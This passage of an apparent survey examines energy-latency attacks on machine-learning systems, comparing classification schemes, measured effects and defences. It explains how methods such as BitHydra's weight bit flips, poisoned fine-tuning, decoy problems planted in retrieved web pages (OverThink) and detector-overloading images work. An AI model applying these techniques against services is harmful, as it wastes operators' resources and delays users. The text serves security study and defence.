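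It is less clear whether this is an energy-latency attack, because the extra computation takes place before the model answers its first query. The finished network has the same layers as before and may need no more energy per picture than a clean one. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues include the attack in their classification but mark its objective as different. It falls outside the definition used here, which concerns the energy or time of an inference.

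Poisoning can still waste a lot of computation during training. Suppose it adds 30 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, so the extra passes equal about 4.5 million inferences. An attack that makes each inference use 1 per cent more computation would have to affect 450 million inferences to waste as much.

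However, poisoning lengthens training only if the victim trains until the network reaches a certain accuracy. If the victim stops after a fixed number of passes over the data, the network ends up less accurate instead, so the poisoning amounts to an attack on accuracy.

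## Attacks that the three axes do not separate well, and other classifications

The four-class tree covers only attackers who change inputs while the model is running or change the model before deployment. Some attackers change the weights of a model that is already running. Others disturb the chip without changing the inputs or the weights.

### Flipping bits in a running model

A bit-flip attack changes a few of the bits that store a running model's weights in memory. The usual method is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and a program that repeatedly accesses one row can disturb neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The program only has to access its own memory, which may be next to the victim's on a shared server.

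Flipping one bit can change a weight a great deal. Many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127, which the program multiplies by a small scale factor. In this format, 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −123.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, use such flips to stop a language model from ending its answers. At each step, the model describes the text so far as a list of numbers *h*. It then scores every possible next token by multiplying *h* by a list of weights for that token and adding up the products. BitHydra alters only the weights for the EOS token. If a flip changes weight *j* by Δ, the odds of stopping, *p*/(1 − *p*), change to

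$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta h_j}$$

With a scale factor of 0.001, the flip from 5 to −123 gives Δ = −0.128. If *h<sub>j</sub>* is 20, the odds of stopping fall to 7.7 per cent of their previous value, so a probability of 0.6 drops to about 0.10. The flip helps the attacker only when *h<sub>j</sub>* is positive, so the best target is a weight whose *h<sub>j</sub>* is large and rarely changes sign.

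Restricting the attack to one token also makes the search manageable. A list of 4,096 weights has 32,768 bits, while a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion. When Yan and colleagues tried flipping bits anywhere in a model, the arithmetic often broke down or the output turned into garbled symbols. BitHydra first finds promising bits by solving a version of the problem in which a bit may take any value between 0 and 1. It then tries flipping the best ones in the model and keeps the flip that lengthens the output most. One to four flips caused endless generation in each of ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights. In Llama3-8B, a single flip made the output for every test prompt reach the length limit.

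Yan and colleagues expect the text to stay fluent because the flips leave the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged. This holds at each step, but the model still has to continue an answer that should have ended, and the user will see the extra text.

*Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (Sistla, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to detectors. Training pushes a detector's confidence towards zero wherever there is no object. The attack alters weights to raise this confidence again and shrink the resulting boxes, so that NMS deletes fewer of them. Phantom Sponges does much the same by altering the picture. Because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, one altered weight can create false boxes across the whole picture. With 31 flips, the attack sent up to 38,000 candidates to NMS and raised latency to 71.6 milliseconds, 20.4 times the normal value.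 By default, the Ultralytics software would cut those candidates to 30,000.

### How realistic the flips are

Both attacks assume that Rowhammer can flip the chosen bits. *ROBBIN* (2026) disputes this, reporting that only about 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable and that the pattern differs between devices. Attackers can get around this to some extent by steering the victim's data onto a suitable part of the memory. Operating systems move data in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. If vulnerable cells were spread at random, one page in 2,000 would have one in the right position, so the attacker would have to search about 8 megabytes on average. Only one page in 4 million would allow two specific flips, which would raise the average search to about 16 gigabytes.

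By this estimate, the single flip on Llama3-8B is fairly plausible. Further flips are much harder for BitHydra than one would expect from their small number, because 4,096 one-byte weights fill exactly one page, and all the flips would fall in that page or the next. The attacker could instead start from the cells that happen to be vulnerable and look for useful flips among them. ROBBIN does this, although it aims to make a classifier give wrong labels.

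Rowhammer may also fail because of the memory chip. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) notes that some chips are not vulnerable and that many have error correction or refresh their cells more often. However, Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which Rowhammer got past common error correction and flipped bits in GPU memory, and Sistla and colleagues cite a tenfold drop over a decade in the number of accesses needed to flip a bit.

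The 2021 paper also describes bit flips as ineffective if the attacker does not know the network's architecture and parameters. BitHydra and the detector attack assume this knowledge. Researchers have since studied attackers who lack such knowledge, as in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026).

### Where the tree would put a bit flip

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues define training-stage attacks as attacks on the model's weights during training or before deployment. BitHydra attacks the weights, but it does so at the inference stage, where the attacker in the tree is assumed to manipulate inputs. Classifying it as a training-stage attack is also a problem, because the tree divides those attacks by how much of the training the attacker controls. BitHydra's attacker can change the weights without controlling any of the training.

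Gu and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They list both bit-flip attacks in their table of inference-stage attacks, but their text discusses them with poisoning, as tampering that persists. ROBBIN is also hard to place by stage, because it plants a backdoor, normally a training-stage attack, in a model that is already running.

The tree also doesn't classify attacks by how long they last. A hostile prompt affects one request, while a poisoned model file affects every request for as long as anyone uses it. A flipped bit affects every user until the server loads a clean copy. Restarting the program may not be enough, because the operating system can keep the altered weights in its file cache and supply them again. The file on disk remains intact, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

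### Disturbing the voltage on a shared chip

Several cloud customers can place circuits on one FPGA, a chip whose wiring users can reconfigure, and these circuits share a power supply. If one customer's circuit suddenly draws a lot of current, the voltage dips, signals in the neighbouring circuits slow down, and the chip may store the result of a multiplication before the calculation has finished.

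*DeepStrike* (2021) exploits this against a neural network running on the same chip. The attacker measures the small voltage fluctuations that the network causes and uses them to time the dips. In tests, the attack greatly reduced the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The attacker does not need to know how the victim implemented the model, but must understand the chip and have a circuit on it.

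DeepStrike attacks accuracy rather than energy or latency. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues mention a similar voltage attack, Neighbors From Hell, which is also meant to cause wrong answers and might raise latency only as a side effect. An energy-latency version could be possible, because a fault that lowered the confidence at an early exit would send the input on to later layers.

Neighbors From Hell is classed as black-box, which is correct with respect to the model. But this label groups the attacker with a customer who sends text to Azure's translator, even though the voltage attacker needs a place on the victim's chip and the customer needs only an account. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues treat hardware faults separately, describing them as attacks that require access to the deployed system. They present sponge poisoning as a way to raise energy use without such access and without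 control over the inputs.

### Differences within a class

The tree records access to the model only for inference-stage attacks, but training-stage attacks also differ in the access they need. Gao and colleagues poisoned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without seeing its weights. SkipSponge needs access to all the biases it changes and, according to Gu and colleagues, also uses up to 1 per cent of the training data. The tree distinguishes these two attackers by their control over training, which SkipSponge's attacker doesn't need, but doesn't record their knowledge of the model.

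For inference-stage attacks, the tree classifies by the attacker's knowledge but not by how much of the input the attacker controls. A genetic search for sponge examples can choose every character of a text. DeepSloth can change each colour value by at most 3 per cent of its range. In OverThink, the attacker writes a web page but cannot ensure that the target model retrieves it.

The tree puts three attacks on vehicles in one class because all three attackers use knowledge of the model, but the attacks reach the model in different ways. Gu and colleagues describe SlowPerception, which projects a pattern into the scene in front of a camera, and CP-FREEZER, which sends manipulated data by radio to a car that combines its own sensor readings with those of other cars. Phantom Sponges alters the digital picture directly. SlowPerception is limited to what the camera picks up from the projected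 light, CP-FREEZER needs the receiving car to accept its messages, and Phantom Sponges needs access to the system between the camera and the detector.

### Classifications with other purposes

The standards institute NIST's general taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, revised in 2025, describes attacks by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. This suits bit flips better than the tree does, because being able to change stored weights is the same capability whether the attacker uses it before or after deployment. Gu and colleagues adopt the 2023 edition's distinction between integrity, availability and confidentiality, but consider that edition mainly a set of definitions, with availability as one small category. The taxonomy is useful because it gives people who work on different kinds of attack the same terms.

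Two other public lists serve as checklists for practitioners. The OWASP Foundation, which publishes guidance on software security, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has entries for denying service and for driving up the victim's costs. Both help developers and analysts recognise the danger, but their categories are too broad to distinguish BitHydra from a long prompt.

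Rathnasuriya and colleagues sort attacks by which of the three quantities in the cost formula given earlier they increase: the computation within a pass, the number of passes, or the number of outputs. An attack's group therefore identifies the quantity to measure. The grouping also helped expose gaps in the research. In 2025, they found no black-box or poisoning attacks on spiking networks or neural ODEs, and comparatively few attacks that increased the number of passes or outputs. The second gap has narrowed. Gu and colleagues' selection of attacks outside driving and object detection contains nine that lengthen generated output and twelve that increase the computation within a pass.

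They also divide attackers into four groups that resemble the tree's classes: white-box attacks on inputs, black-box attacks on inputs, data poisoning, and model poisoning. The last two differ in what the attacker alters rather than in how much of the training they control. This settles the dispute over sponge poisoning fairly easily, because an attacker who changes even a few training updates is poisoning the model.

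Some attacks on shared systems don't fit the three workload groups. Overloading two experts slows a mixture-of-experts model without adding multiplications. The Fill and Squeeze attack delays harmless requests without making their answers longer.

Gu and colleagues separate the bottleneck, the step that becomes expensive, from the delivery channel, the route by which the attacker makes it expensive. They distinguish seven channels:

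- altered digital inputs
- physical signals to a sensor
- prompts and other requests
- retrieved documents and tool descriptions
- messages between cars or agents
- training data and backdoors
- tampering with weights or hardware

Another classification divides attacks by channel and bottleneck, and records the attacker's knowledge of the model separately. The division is mainly meant to help with defence. The channel determines where a defender might find traces of the attack, and the bottleneck determines which limit contains it. For instance, a prompt filter finds nothing wrong with a harmless question to a model whose bits an attacker has flipped, but a limit on output tokens enforced by the serving program still stops the answer.

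A single channel can include attackers with very different access. "Tampering with weights or hardware" covers both SkipSponge, where someone could upload an altered model from anywhere, and BitHydra, where the attacker must run a program on the victim's server. "Training data and backdoors" covers both a contractor who runs the whole training process and a stranger who contributes a few samples. Bottlenecks can also overlap. The original sponge examples affect both activation density and the number of tokens, and SlowTrack, an attack on cameras in cars, overloads both NMS and the tracker behind it.

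Zhang and colleagues classify attacks on language models by how they affect the generated text. They distinguish overthinking, where the model stays on the task and stops normally, from unbounded drift, where it loses the task or its ability to stop, typically by repeating itself. The distinction can help researchers who study why a model keeps writing, but it is hard to apply. BitHydra and Engorgio both suppress the EOS token, which keeps the model from stopping normally, yet Zhang and colleagues list BitHydra under overthinking and Engorgio under drift.

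### Six attacks under two classifications

The table applies the tree and the scheme of Gu and colleagues to six attacks.

| Attack | Class in the tree | Bottleneck | Delivery channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSloth | Inference stage, white-box | Early exits | Altered digital input |
| Engorgio | Inference stage, white-box | Output length | Prompt |
| OverThink | Inference stage, black-box | Reasoning length | Retrieved content |
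| Sponge poisoning | Training stage, full control | Activation density | Training data and backdoors |
| Poisoned fine-tuning of GPT-4o | Training stage, partial control | Output length | Training data and backdoors |
| BitHydra | Unclear | Output length | Tampering with weights or hardware |

DeepSloth and Engorgio share a class in the tree, but an operator would have to respond to them differently. DeepSloth's effect has a fixed maximum, while Engorgio's depends largely on the output limit the operator sets. Engorgio, the GPT-4o attack and BitHydra are at three different positions in the tree, but the same limit on output tokens would contain all of them.

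OverThink and ReasoningBomb belong to the same class, and both lengthen a model's reasoning. A provider can close the account that sends ReasoningBomb's puzzles, but closing accounts doesn't work against OverThink because the requests come from innocent users. Classifying attacks by delivery channel separates the two.

Conversely, the tree separates sponge poisoning from the GPT-4o attack more clearly than the delivery channel does. Inspecting the training data can reveal the long repetitive answer used in the GPT-4o attack, but it can't reveal sponge poisoning, which works through the loss function. The right precaution against sponge poisoning is to check who runs the training.

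| Distinction | Four-class tree | Bottleneck and delivery channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which step becomes expensive | Lost | Kept |
| What the attacker alters | Only "input" or "model" | Mostly kept |
| Knowledge of the weights | Kept for inference-stage attacks | Lost unless recorded separately |
| Running the training or only supplying data | Kept | Lost |
| How long the effect lasts | Roughly implied by the stage | Mostly implied by the channel |
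| Who sends the costly request | Lost | Often implied by the channel |

### The case for the simple tree

The tree's terms are familiar from attacks on accuracy and privacy. A security team that already asks whether outsiders can obtain its model's weights, or whether a supplier could tamper with the training, can ask the same questions about energy and latency attacks without first learning how NMS works. Much of the earlier security work also applies. Rowhammer attacks on neural networks targeted accuracy before BitHydra used them to suppress the EOS token, and both kinds of attack call for the same precautions against a malicious user on the same server.

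The tree's questions may also stay useful longer than a list of bottlenecks. Some new detectors work without NMS, and most current language models have no ReLU zeros for an attacker to remove. But a company that offers a model through a public interface will still face customers who can't see the weights, and a company that buys a trained model will still depend on the seller.

The tree would handle most of the hard cases if it also classified attacks by what the attacker alters: the input, a document, the training data, the training program, the stored weights or the chip. BitHydra would then be a white-box attack on stored weights after deployment, a description that specialists in accuracy attacks would understand.

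## How large the measured effects are

Published results range from an energy increase of less than 1 per cent to a response time 6,000 times as long. Some models are far more exposed than others, but much of the range comes from what researchers chose to measure and the baseline they compared it with.

### Measures and baselines

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list 16 measures, and most published results use one of five. Energy is closest to what the victim pays for, but for image classifiers researchers usually estimate it on a simulated chip. The number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the hardware, but it may not predict time well, because fetching data from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Users notice latency. For text generators, researchers often count decoder calls.

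The fifth measure is the share of saved operations that an attack recovers. The SlowFormer study introduced it for vision transformers that prune tokens:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{F_{\text{attack}}-F_{\min}}{F_{\max}-F_{\min}}$$

*F*<sub>max</sub> is the number of operations in the standard network, which skips nothing. *F*<sub>min</sub> and *F*<sub>attack</sub> are the numbers that the efficient network needs for the clean and altered pictures. If the three values are 10, 6 and 9 billion, the attack recovers 75 per cent of the saving and multiplies the operations by 1.5. If a less efficient network needs 9 billion operations for the clean picture and 10 billion under attack, the attack recovers the whole saving but adds only 11 per cent. A high recovered share therefore means that the attack prevents the network from skipping operations, but the increase in total operations can still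 be small. DeSparsify, another attack on token pruning, makes three kinds of vision transformer keep all their tokens, which according to Gu and colleagues raises the number of operations by 44 to 100 per cent.

Several studies report the percentage increase over the clean input, which is easy to confuse with a factor. AntiNODE's attack on neural ODEs, for example, has a reported figure of "335 per cent higher", which means a factor of 4.35. Averages of such increases can also mislead. If an attack slows one input from 1 to 10 milliseconds and leaves another at 100, the average increase is 450 per cent, but the total time rises by only about 9 per cent.

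DeepSloth's slowdown factor depends heavily on the baseline. When Hong and colleagues split a network between a small device and a server, the attack raised average latency to about 11 milliseconds on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. That is 22 times the normal latency on CIFAR-10, where most pictures normally stayed on the device and latency averaged 0.5 milliseconds, but only 1.5 times the normal average of 7.4 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet. Hong and colleagues give a factor of 1.5 to 5 for this setup, but as Gu and colleagues point out, that factor compares the added latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker takes to alter each picture.

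### Six attacks on the same classifiers

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues made the only comparison that covers several classes of attack in a common setup. They ran six attacks on activation sparsity against ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, using the same datasets and energy estimation method. The table gives the average energy per image in millijoules, with the change from the clean network in brackets. For the backdoor attack, the images contain the trigger.

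| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.57 | 50.86 | 82.23 | 82.34 |
| Sponge examples, gradient | 50.64 (+0.1%) | 48.14 (−5.3%) | 81.75 (−0.6%) | 79.04 (−4.0%) |
| Sponge examples, genetic search | 51.22 (+1.3%) | 51.73 (+1.7%) | 82.14 (−0.1%) | 81.97 (−0.4%) |
| Nearly uniform pictures | 51.66 (+2.2%) | 52.43 (+3.1%) | 81.12 (−1.3%) | 82.79 (+0.5%) |
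| Sparsity attack | 50.68 (+0.2%) | 50.91 (+0.1%) | 82.88 (+0.8%) | 82.52 (+0.2%) |
| Sponge poisoning | 50.88 (+0.6%) | 51.30 (+0.9%) | 83.03 (+1.0%) | 84.29 (+2.4%) |
| Energy backdoor | 50.98 (+0.8%) | 52.15 (+2.5%) | 83.96 (+2.1%) | 84.89 (+3.1%) |

No attack raised average energy by more than 3.1 per cent, and the gradient version of the sponge examples lowered it in three of the four cases. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the gradient version's optimiser, L-BFGS, which is sensitive to the starting point. They consider the genetic search more stable.

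The increases were small because zero-skipping saved these networks little energy to begin with, and the attacks undid only a small part of that saving. The clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 already used 86.59 per cent of the energy it would use without zero-skipping, so by the 1/*r* bound no attack on sparsity could add more than about 15 per cent to the average. Nearly uniform pictures added 2.2 per cent, which undid 14 per cent of the saving. In the other three cases, the strongest attack undid between 9 and 20 per cent of the saving.

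Energy use also varies across ordinary pictures by about as much as the attacks raise it. The ratio for the clean ResNet-18 ranged from 84.96 to 88.30 per cent across the CIFAR-10 test pictures and reached 88.46 per cent for nearly uniform pictures. An attacker who repeatedly sent the test picture that uses the most energy would raise energy use by 2.0 per cent without altering anything.

Attacks that required more access did not have larger effects. Nearly uniform pictures need no copy of the model, yet they had a larger effect than both gradient attacks in three of the four cases. This comparison is slightly unfair to the sparsity attack, which is designed to preserve a correct label, because a uniform picture has no correct label. The backdoor had the largest effect on MobileNet-V2, but much of the increase was present without the trigger. All six attacks exploit the same bottleneck, so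 the comparison does not show how they would rank against attacks on detectors or text generators.

### Why the results for sponge poisoning disagree

Cinà and colleagues reported a 22 per cent increase in energy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the increase in the rerun was 0.6 per cent. The two groups started from different baselines. The clean network in the original study had an energy ratio of 0.749, so an attack could increase its energy by up to 34 per cent. In the rerun, the maximum possible increase was about 15 per cent.

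The baseline explains only about half of the gap. In the original study, poisoning removed 66 per cent of the saving. If it had removed the same share in the rerun, energy would have risen by about 10 per cent. It removed only 4 per cent, so the attack was much weaker. The rerun may have used less suitable values of σ and λ. A low λ alone seems unlikely to explain this unless it was very low, because the original experiments still found increases of at least 12 per cent at λ = 1.

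The higher baseline may come from image size. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and Tiny ImageNet images are 64, so a convolutional network should need much more energy for Tiny ImageNet. Yet the clean ResNet-18 used almost the same energy on both, and only slightly less than the 51.75 millijoules that Shumailov and colleagues estimated for full-sized ImageNet photographs. This suggests that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues enlarged all the images to one standard size. Enlarging a small image makes it smoother, which tends to leave more activations non-zero. If Cinà and colleagues kept the images small, their clean network would have had more zeros for the attack to remove.

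According to Gu and colleagues, te Lintelo and colleagues, who designed SkipSponge, also could not reproduce the original results for sponge examples on image classifiers, and put the increase at about 3 per cent at most. The disagreement is small, because Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found at most 3.6 per cent with the gradient attack. Neither the failed replication nor the common setup is evidence about the much larger increases for language models. SkipSponge raised energy by 1.4 to 13.1 per cent in its designers' tests, depending on the network and dataset, and nobody seems to have checked those figures independently.

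### An independent test of attacks on NMS

Attacks on object detectors have been tested more thoroughly. *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) introduces EVADE, a framework for testing whether such attacks would work in practice. It applies EVADE to the four attacks on NMS with public code: Overload, Phantom Sponges, its refinement Beyond PhantomSponges, and Daedalus, which was designed to cause false detections rather than delays. The tests covered 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms, 3 model deployment formats, 3 datasets and 3 defences, and used 114 sets of attacked images.

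They conclude that the attacks do not produce the claimed increases in latency and, in their current form, "are just fantasy". Gu and colleagues describe the tests in detail and find the results mixed but mostly unfavourable to the attacks. Pictures made for one YOLO version or model size did not work on another, so the attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim runs. The universal changes made by Phantom Sponges and its refinement also stopped working when the dataset changed, even from one collection of road scenes to another. However, exporting the same model to a different file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload also worked after the model's numbers were rounded to 8 bits.

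Monteuuis and colleagues estimated latency from the number of candidate boxes passed to NMS, instead of timing each attack on each platform. They timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with the delays that applications can tolerate. On a GPU, exceeding a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds would take more boxes than the detectors can produce. On a CPU, YOLOv5 could reach 2 seconds, while YOLOv8, which passes fewer candidates to NMS, stayed under 500 milliseconds.

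One comparison of attacks and defences counted the boxes that remain after non-maximum suppression (NMS). The usual limit of 300 detections distorts this count. Suppose one attack sends 400 non-overlapping boxes to NMS and another sends 20,000. NMS makes about 80,000 comparisons for the first and 200 million for the second, but both attacks score 300. Lowering the limit to 10 reduced the scores of four attacks from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, compared with 5 for harmless pictures. These lower scores don't show that the defence works, because the limit doesn't reduce the work of NMS itself.

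The other two defences alter the picture before the detector processes it, so they could in principle reduce the work too. PDM-Pure tries to remove the attacker's changes, and it brought the box count back to normal for all four attacks on three models. JPEG compression did the same for three of the four attacks on a small YOLOv8 model, but Overload still left 55 boxes. It was less effective on YOLOv12. The researchers again counted the boxes left after NMS and did not measure the time saved.

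The attacks' designers had found much larger effects. In *Overload*, a small YOLOv5 model running on NVIDIA's Jetson NX, a computer for robots and cameras, took about 16.4 milliseconds to process an ordinary picture. Attacked pictures took about 13 times as long, or roughly 213 milliseconds, well over the 100 milliseconds that Monteuuis and colleagues consider out of reach on a GPU. It is hard to tell which result applies to a given product because, according to Gu and colleagues, the original evaluations left out the settings that matter most, including the picture size, the confidence threshold and the version of NMS. The designers had also allowed 30,000 detections instead of 300, which raised the box counts they reported.

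Part of the disagreement is about how much delay a system can tolerate. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors for small devices to withstand latency attacks. Gu and colleagues report that the attacked detector ran at 13 frames per second without this training and at 43 with it. At 13 frames per second, each frame takes 77 milliseconds, which meets a 100-millisecond budget but is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds.

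In its strongest setting, the Groundswell attack increased the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, past the 30-millisecond limit its designers had set. But the detector then found only 18 per cent of the objects it had originally detected. In the setting that hid the attack best, the detector still found 64 per cent, but the total time was 24.0 milliseconds, within the limit.

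EVADE covers only YOLO detectors. It leaves out DetStorm, which projects patterns into the scene in front of a camera and, according to its designers, causes delays of up to 8.1 seconds. DetStorm's code is not public, and Monteuuis and colleagues only infer that the attack shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges.

### Output limits and the size of a factor

For text generators, the largest factors depend heavily on a setting that the operator chooses. If a harmless answer has *b* tokens and an attack reaches a share *q* of the output limit *L*, output length grows by a factor of

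$$\frac{qL}{b}$$

If harmless answers are 200 tokens long and an attack produces answers that reach 90 per cent of the output limit, the attack lengthens answers by a factor of 9 when the limit is 2,000 tokens and by a factor of 90 when it is 20,000. An operator who raises the limit this much for a few customers therefore makes the same attack look ten times as strong.

By changing a single character or token, NMTSloth made translations take 1.85 to 32.5 times as long on a CPU (an increase of 85 to 3,153 per cent). A translation that normally has 17 tokens would reach about the top of this range if it ran to 550 tokens, a typical limit for public translation models.

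The share *q* can also vary for the same attack. The Engorgio paper reports that its prompts usually reach more than 90 per cent of the limit. In tests of LoopLLM, methods that delay the EOS token reached only about 20 per cent, while LoopLLM reached over 90. Gu and colleagues explain that such methods become less able to delay the EOS token as the text gets longer. An attack that reaches a short limit may therefore stop far short of a long one.

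Attacks on reasoning often end before reaching any output limit, so the measured increase depends more on the harmless question used as the baseline. It also depends on how the attacker delivers the text. OverThink raised the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times with a decoy problem that works with any question, but by at most 7.8 times when the attacker fitted the decoy to the surrounding text. AutoDoS's designers report that a service took more than 250 times as long to respond, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the attack produced responses only about ten times the length of those to short factual questions. These two results compare different quantities on different models, so they don't contradict each other. Applying either to another service requires knowing that service's output limit and the length of its usual answers.

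### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

Even an accurate factor for one component gives little idea of what happens to the whole system. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, creates false objects that the tracker must match from frame to frame. Its designers report that tracking took 453.8 times as long on average, but that the whole camera pipeline took only 28.4 times as long. If an attack multiplies the time of one stage by *A*, and that stage normally takes a share *f* of the total, the total grows by a factor of

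$$1+f(A-1)$$

provided the stages run one after another and the others take as long as before. The two averages fit if tracking normally takes about 6 per cent of the time, since 1 + 0.06 × 452.8 ≈ 28.2. The detector, which takes most of the time, does not slow down to the same extent and dilutes the effect.

Gu and colleagues use this formula to work out when the system misses a deadline. If the pipeline normally takes *T* and must finish within *D*, the attack has to reach

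$$A>1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}$$

A pipeline that takes 30 milliseconds and spends 6 per cent of that on tracking misses a 33-millisecond deadline once tracking takes 2.7 times as long. It would miss a 100-millisecond deadline only if tracking took about 40 times as long. An attack that stops one car from reacting in time can therefore be harmless in a car with a longer deadline.

*TrackFlood* (2026) targets trackers behind detectors that don't use NMS. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a universal change of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 made the pipeline 1.09 to 1.47 times as slow with a common tracker, ByteTrack, and it never missed the 33-millisecond deadline. Changes of up to 32 steps, which are much easier to see, made the pipeline up to 13.54 times as slow with another tracker, OC-SORT, and it missed every deadline.

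The effect also depends on the hardware and software. When other researchers ran SlowTrack on the same type of Jetson with ByteTrack, tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of 43 instead of 453.8. Every frame still missed a 50-millisecond deadline. The average number of objects in the tracker's memory rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, so the delay can continue after the attacked frames.

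### Queues, spare capacity and fallbacks

On a shared server, spare capacity matters more than the delay of any one request. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying service times, the average time from arrival to completion is

$$\frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where *s* is the average time needed to serve a request and ρ is the share of the server's capacity in use. Suppose an attack multiplies the number of requests that reach the server by 2.16. If the server was 20 per cent busy, requests take 1.4 times as long. If it was 40 per cent busy, they take 4.4 times as long. At 50 per cent, the new demand exceeds the server's capacity, and the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

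GateDrain attacks systems in which a small device answers easy inputs and passes uncertain ones to a model in the cloud. It alters images to lower the device's confidence, which raised the share of inputs passed on from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent, a factor of 2.16. The attacker sent no extra requests. In simulations of a server near capacity, the 99th-percentile waiting time for harmless requests rose by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

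The size of the effect also depends heavily on what is measured. For Fill and Squeeze, the attack on the scheduler of a language-model server, Wang, Fan and colleagues report an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times for the first token, which affects users whose requests are waiting in the queue, but only 1.5 to 4 times for each later token, which affects users whose answers have already begun.

Limits and timeouts can prevent long delays but may cause a system to discard data instead. AESOP attacks systems in which one model's output determines which other models run. When its designers added batching, a limit on stored work and confidence thresholds, the attacked system could either keep all its data and slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second, or keep up by discarding 96.7 per cent of the data. A test that measured only the latency of completed requests would not count the discarded data.

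The effect of a missed deadline depends on how the system reacts. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. Delay may not be the only cause, because in the later Jetson tests the attack also reduced a standard tracking-accuracy score from 57.19 to 1.08. A car that brakes to a safe stop when its vision system falls behind might avoid many of these crashes, but the attacker could then leave it stopped in the road.

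## Which defences remain for each class of attack

The attack stage determines what a defender can inspect. In an inference-stage attack, the defender can inspect a suspicious input and sometimes a series of queries. After a training-stage attack, the inputs that increase energy use or latency come from ordinary users and look normal, so the defender has to examine the model or its training data.

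| Class | What the defender can examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inference stage, white-box | The input | The attacker can optimise the input against a known filter |
| Inference stage, black-box | The input and any search queries | The attacker can search elsewhere or use many accounts |
| Training stage, full control | The finished model | The defender may have no clean model for comparison |
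| Training stage, partial control | The training data and the model | A few samples may hide in a large dataset |

### Filtering the input

DefQ is a filter against DeepSloth, the attack that keeps pictures from leaving at early exits. Like JPEG compression, it describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels by the strength of 64 frequencies, from smooth shading to fine detail, and rounds each strength to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, a strength of 42 becomes 40. If the attacker raises it to 44, it still becomes 40 and the change disappears, but if the attacker raises it to 46, it becomes 50 and the change survives. DefQ chooses the steps to remove the frequencies that DeepSloth typically alters, and a camera can apply them when it compresses the picture. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, DefQ restored the early-exit rate to at least 85 per cent on three networks.

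DefQ's designers conjectured that such filters would also withstand attackers who know about them, because rounding leaves no useful gradient. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve settings of simple filters, including JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and random resizing. The tests used the system described earlier, in which a small device passes uncertain pictures to the cloud. For filters that round, the adapted attack ran the real filter but ignored it when computing the gradient. For random filters, it averaged the gradient over eight random versions.

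Without a filter, the attack sent nearly every picture to the cloud. The best of the twelve filters lowered the share to 85.6 per cent when the attacker did not account for it. Once the attacker adapted, the share was at least 99.8 per cent with every filter. On ordinary pictures, the filters reduced the device's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. DefQ was not among the twelve, and its steps are tailored to DeepSloth, so its resistance to an adapted attack is still unknown. But the results give little reason to rely on the conjecture.

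Defenders can also train the model to tolerate hostile inputs. The survey describes defenders who fine-tuned an early-exit version of the language model BERT on sentences with about 20 per cent of the words swapped or replaced with synonyms. Under attack, the average exit then fell from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than for harmless text. However, accuracy on harmless text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

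Prompts that increase a language model's energy use or latency are hard to recognise, and ReasoningBomb's puzzles got past the tested detectors in 98.4 to 99.8 per cent of cases.

Cinà and colleagues point out that a service can store past queries and block users who send many similar ones. This would hinder an attacker who resends a few sponge examples. It would also hinder one who runs a genetic search, because each new string inherits long stretches from its parents. It would not stop a blind attacker who sends each input once.

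### Hiding the model

Keeping the weights secret stops attackers from using the model's gradients directly, but they can still transfer attacks from another model or exploit timing. In the GateDrain experiments by Gu and colleagues, changes prepared on a different network raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 69.4 per cent. An attacker who learned only whether each picture went to the cloud raised the share to 88.5 per cent by trying up to 30 random patterns per picture.

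An attacker could use response times to tell whether the device or the cloud model processed a picture, since the device answered in 1.30 milliseconds on average and the cloud model took 27.4. The researchers assumed that the attacker could see this difference and did not test it over a real network, where delays vary. An attacker might partly overcome that variation by averaging repeated measurements.

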